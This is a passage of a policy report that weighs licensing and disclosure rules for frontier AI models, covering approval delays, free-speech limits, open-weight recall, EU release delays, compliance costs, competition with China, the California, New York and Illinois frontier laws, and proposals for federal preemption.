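- Many organisations share the work of building and using an AI product, so it is unclear who should need the licence.

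The second problem is the most serious for a licensing office. A trial with several thousand patients can measure how often a drug damages the liver, because the patients resemble the people who will take it, but no comparable trial can measure how often criminals will use a model to attack a power grid. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation, and they expect better testing and experience with other AI rules to make it more practical.

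### Licensing without agreed standards

The main requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework include evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the main requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, and that governments would need to develop those methods before they could enforce the requirements properly.

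The lack of standards is a problem for every power in the first table, but it is worst under licensing. An ambiguous test result leaves a model on the market if officials have to prove danger, but keeps it off if the developer has to prove safety, as under licensing. Anthropic's biology tests showed neither that its models were dangerous nor that they were safe, so a licensing office would have had no good basis for approving or rejecting them.

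Advocates of strict rules answer that developers already make these decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate in September to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their argument is persuasive about who should decide, but it does not supply the missing tests. A government that wrote standards too soon might approve models because they passed easy tests.

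A regulator would also need far more staff. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which is more than ABC News reported, and considers even that too small for systematic reviews. Without more money, a mandatory system would lead to long queues or careless approvals.

### The cost of waiting

The FDA aims to finish a standard new-drug review about ten months after accepting the application. That would be far too long for most frontier models, because a comparable open-weight model could appear before the regulator finished. A 30-day review fits the pace of AI better, although it gives testers little time to find rare abilities.

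How much delay is worthwhile depends on what the review finds. Suppose a model would bring its users $500 million in benefits a month, and the disaster that regulators fear would cost $100 billion. A one-month review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of disaster by at least

$500 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.5 percentage points.

The reduction is probably much smaller than that for an ordinary chatbot update, but it could easily be larger for a model that can break into well-defended systems. This is a good argument for giving every model a quick test and licensing only those that cross a capability threshold. The example leaves out the effect on competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releasing and exporting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell theirs.

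Deadlines can prevent endless delay, but they also pressure reviewers. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the pattern is real, a fixed 30-day limit could have the same effect on AI reviewers, especially if every company finishes a model at about the same time. A law could let the regulator extend a review once, with written reasons.

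### Political misuse and free speech

A government that licenses models could favour companies whose leaders support the president, or demand changes to how a model answers political questions in return for approval. An official could do this without openly refusing anyone, because a few unexplained delays could cost a company a great deal.

The events of June do not show that the administration did this, but it would be hard for anyone to find out, since the government never published its criteria. Public standards, written reasons and quick access to a court would make abuse easier to detect. A legislature can build these into a licensing law, so the risk of abuse is partly a reason to replace the present informal system with a formal one. But the law would also give officials a regular opportunity to interfere, which they don't have if they can act only in an emergency.

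American licensing could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring a licence to export the source code of encryption software was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules, so the case set no binding precedent. Its reasoning may also apply less well to a model's parameters, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A court might still protect a researcher who wanted to publish a model's parameters.

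### Models that nobody can recall

The order to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worked because Anthropic had not published the models' parameters. An emergency halt or the EU's power to recall a model would have little effect on open-weight copies that people had already downloaded.

The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A regulator that wrongly delays an open release by a month can still allow it later, but it can't recall parameters that have already been published. For hosted models, a law could follow the FDA's approach to early drug trials and let a company go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator objects. It could require explicit approval only before a developer publishes the parameters of a model with dangerous capabilities.

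Even that would bind only developers under American jurisdiction. Chinese companies would not need an American licence to publish their models in China. American licensing could mainly restrict companies such as Amazon, while criminals downloaded Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM. It would do more if China adopted a similar rule, or if American developers were again the first to publish a model with a dangerous ability.

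## What does separate regulation cost, and who pays?

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for some AI models, mainly because of data-protection law, which also applies to ordinary AI. Rules specific to frontier models have not yet caused clear delays. Their costs fall mostly on a few very large companies, although the EU's lower compute threshold could raise costs for small companies.

### Delayed releases in Europe

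GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% of the releases reached the EU late or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all. Those rates give

11% × 375 + 7% × 375 ≈ 41 + 26 = 67 cases,

close to the 68 in the study, so a model withheld from both markets presumably counts twice.

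The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The method is weak because companies rarely publish their internal reasons, and a company that wants a law changed may blame that law for a delay that had several causes.

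Data-protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Image, audio and video features had more trouble than text features. The UK has broadly similar law but had fewer delays, probably because EU regulators enforced their law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, clear guidance on the AI Act could prevent some delays without weakening the Act.

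People who wanted the best available model lost little. Users in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model. Users in the EU waited once, 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could use the model as soon as Americans could. Meta delayed or withheld the most, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) reports that Meta withheld an advanced model from the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty. But that uncertainty could have been about data protection, the AI Act or both.

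The study cannot show what the AI Act will do now that the Commission can enforce it. The duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, after the data ended. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached Europe late, so the duties alone did not seem to deter companies, but the prospect of a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover might.

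American security policy may already be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than separate regulation. Several models in 2026 were released only to selected organisations, and export controls in June removed Anthropic's two best models from the market.

A delay can also have benefits. According to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, the consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb argue that companies should build products that protect people's safety and privacy. The GovAI figures count the models Europeans missed but not any harm they avoided.

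### What compliance costs a developer

The most relevant official estimate comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. Companies with very large models or computing clusters would have had to report every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

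Three industry groups called that far too low. An executive at a payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per developer. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their first-year estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. None of these numbers is very reliable. When a federal watchdog reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

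Even the high figures are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that a training run at the American compute threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. The comparison below assumes $80 million for the run and $100.61 for each hour of work, which is the lawyer's wage in a Californian impact assessment that Rinehart cites.

| Cost | Amount a year | Share of an $80 million training run |
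|---|---|---|
| Reporting, official estimate (333 hours) | $34,000 | 0.04% |
| Reporting, highest chatbot estimate (1,140 hours) | $115,000 | 0.1% |
| Reporting, highest industry figure | $815,500 | 1.0% |
| Audit at level 2 | $1 million or more | 1.3% or more |

The audit figure is Brundage and colleagues' guess. The table leaves out the most expensive work, which is testing models, securing them and monitoring what they do. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is a costly example, but the company chose to do much more than the state laws require.

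Estimates for the EU are harder to apply to frontier models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites a cost of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems and models into compliance with the AI Act, and an overhead of up to 17% on development costs. If both maximums described the same project, it would cost

€400,000 ÷ 17% ≈ €2.4 million,

which is far too little for a frontier model. The figures fit an ordinary AI product better.

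Rules on ordinary uses can cost much more in total because they cover so many businesses. California's official assessment put the first-year cost of its privacy rules on automated decisions at $835 million, assuming they would apply to between 13,000 and 52,000 businesses. The Commerce Department's rule would have covered 15 companies, and the 5,000 hours of work it required would have cost about $500,000 at the lawyer's wage. The two rules demand different things, so the comparison does not show that frontier regulation is better value.

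Taxpayers bear some of the cost too. According to a fiscal analysis by the California Legislature, enforcing SB 53's whistleblower provisions could cost the state a significant but unknown amount. New York instead charges large developers for the running costs of its new office, and the Department of Financial Services sets each developer's share.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

A company that can easily afford compliance might welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Some evidence supports this suspicion. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models in 2023. Anthropic later published a proposal for a transparency law.

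But large companies have mostly tried to weaken or block the rules. Industry strongly opposed SB 1047, and legislators in both California and New York removed mandatory outside audits from their later bills after companies objected. CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, joined a letter opposing California's bill and asked New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. It sets out its case in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). In late 2025 a coalition of technology companies tried to get Congress to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

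According to *Becoming Ungovernable*, Anthropic wanted transparency rules, but it belongs, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, to a trade group that praised the White House's plan for overriding state laws.

The content of the laws is a better guide to who gains than lobbying, which is weak evidence because a company can misjudge its own interests. CSIS finds that the state bills that passed were the modest ones that matched existing industry practice. Established developers therefore had to change little, while a newcomer has to write a safety framework and set up reporting channels from scratch.

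The American size exemptions remove most of that disadvantage, because only companies with more than $500 million in revenue need a safety framework and, in Illinois, an audit. If these together cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on them, while a rival with $20 billion would spend 0.01%. The smaller company would spend 40 times as large a share of its revenue, but that is still unlikely to keep it out of a market where a single training run costs $80 million.

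Discouraging new developers is a more serious concern in Europe, where the duties for models with systemic risk apply regardless of revenue and start at a tenth of the compute. At the same price per operation, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs $8 million, so $2 million of compliance would add a quarter. Nobody knows whether European compliance costs that much, but a small developer could reasonably stay just below the threshold to avoid the risk.

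Licensing would deter new companies more than either system does, because a start-up with only one product would have nothing to sell while it waited for approval, whereas an established company could keep selling its existing model.

CCIA makes the opposite complaint, that the state laws wrongly single out large developers when small ones can build models just as risky. A legislature can't fully satisfy both critics, because lowering the revenue threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also burden more newcomers.

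### Open-weight developers

Rules that hold a developer responsible for every later use of its model are especially hard on open-weight developers, who can't see or control what other people do with their copies. CCIA warned in October 2025 that New York's bill, as then written, would expose these developers to lawsuits over harms they had not caused, and that many projects would shut down or leave the state.

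That was a reasonable objection to the original bill, which would have required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The amended law follows California's and requires disclosure, which an open-weight developer can manage as easily as anyone else. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined requires developers to be able to shut a model down, which was one of SB 1047's most disputed provisions. CCIA's remaining, narrower complaint is that SB 53 does not make clear that a developer's duties end when an unrelated company substantially modifies its model.

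The EU also requires developers to reduce systemic risks. Open-weight developers can't do this with filters that users can remove. They may have to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which would make the model somewhat less useful, or not release the model in Europe.

Meta released its open-weight Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe in April 2025, four months before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The Act may have been part of the reason European businesses lost access to models they could have run themselves. CEPS (2026) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which open-weight developers gradually adopt safer release practices because they want to sell in Europe.

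### Competition with China

The Trump administration's AI policy aims to keep the United States ahead of China by removing regulation that it considers an obstacle. The lead is certainly narrow on general ability. In the ratings that Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) takes from Stanford's AI Index, based on which of two answers people prefer, Anthropic's best model scores 1,503 and Alibaba's scores 1,449. On the standard formula for such ratings, people would choose the American answer

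1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−54/400)) ≈ 58%

of the time. The American lead in cyberattack skill was much larger when the US and British governments tested Kimi K3.

American frontier regulation can't explain why the general lead is so small, because American and Chinese models had been trading first place since early 2025, before the first state frontier law took effect in January 2026. Given the costs above, publishing a safety framework also seems unlikely to slow a developer down much.

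Delay matters more when the lead is narrow. If a Chinese competitor is four months behind, a mandatory 30-day review before each release would cut the developer's market lead by about a quarter. The developer would keep its head start in research, because its staff could still use the model internally unless the law forbade that too. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to slow licensing, but a weak one to disclosure rules, which need not delay a release.

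The state laws also apply to foreign companies. According to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, SB 53 is not limited to developers based in California, and New York's law covers models that a company deploys or operates in the state. A Chinese company with a large enough model and enough revenue would have the same duties as an American one, although an American attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

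CSIS argues that good rules could even help American companies abroad by increasing trust in their technology. That is plausible for a bank or a foreign government choosing a supplier, but the popularity of cheap Chinese open-weight models suggests that many customers care more about price than trust.

### How different are the state laws?

In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of what he called a patchwork of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Patchwork is a fair description of AI law in general. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

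The three frontier laws are much more alike. They share their thresholds, their definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all the content of the safety framework. Dunne considers them a single coherent regime, to which each state has added a layer. Gluck, CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describe the remaining differences, but they disagree about Illinois's reporting deadline.

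| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) |
| Company must register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats |

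A developer can comply with all three by publishing the same framework everywhere, reporting within 72 hours, filing two registrations and paying for one audit. This is inconvenient for a company with $500 million in revenue, but gives it little reason to leave the country.

Michigan is considering a bill that could make the patchwork of rules worse. It would cover developers based on how much they spend on computing, instead of on compute and revenue, and would let them decide whether and how to report incidents.

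S&P Global (2025) reports that CCIA, whose members would benefit from a ten-year pause on state AI laws, claims the pause would save the federal government $600 billion, or $60 billion a year. That figure covers state AI laws of every kind, and very little of it could come from the cost of complying with frontier laws. If 15 developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance, the total would be $30 million, or 0.05% of the claimed annual saving.

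### What would federal override remove?

Congress has twice refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year pause on such laws from a budget bill, and in December Republican leaders left a similar measure out of the defence bill (Axios, *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*, 2025). Both measures would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Trump then signed an order threatening to withhold federal money from states with burdensome AI laws. Dunne credits the order with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

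The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In return, Congress would have created federal transparency rules and licensed auditors.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the federal half of the draft the best frontier framework anyone had proposed. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its current budget, and let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. California can't set such a minimum, and Bullock notes that xAI gets by with a bare-bones document. The draft would also have required companies to report some incidents that hurt nobody, although it left out the states' category for deceptive models.

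Bullock still thinks the draft would have done more harm than good, because its override went far beyond the three frontier laws. Courts tend to consider what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from giving such orders. By the same reasoning, a state law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model would probably be struck down, even if it was worded as a regulation of use.

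Bullock expects that the draft bill, though about catastrophic risk, would almost certainly also have overridden Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Rejected job applicants in Colorado could then have lost their right to an explanation. The bill might also have overridden some child-safety rules for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum is less sure that it would have affected laws outside frontier AI, since the draft exempted rules on how companies offer and use AI after release.

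It would also have blocked whatever the states might pass between 2027 and 2029. That matters because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, and three years is a long time in this field. But a state has far less capacity than the federal government to supervise audits or write technical rules for companies elsewhere in the country.

The FRONTIER Act that followed in July overrode less state law. According to BillTrack50, it barred new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier risks, but left consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. This would have been much closer to an even exchange. The three bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in force, so developers would face both a federal regulator and the states.
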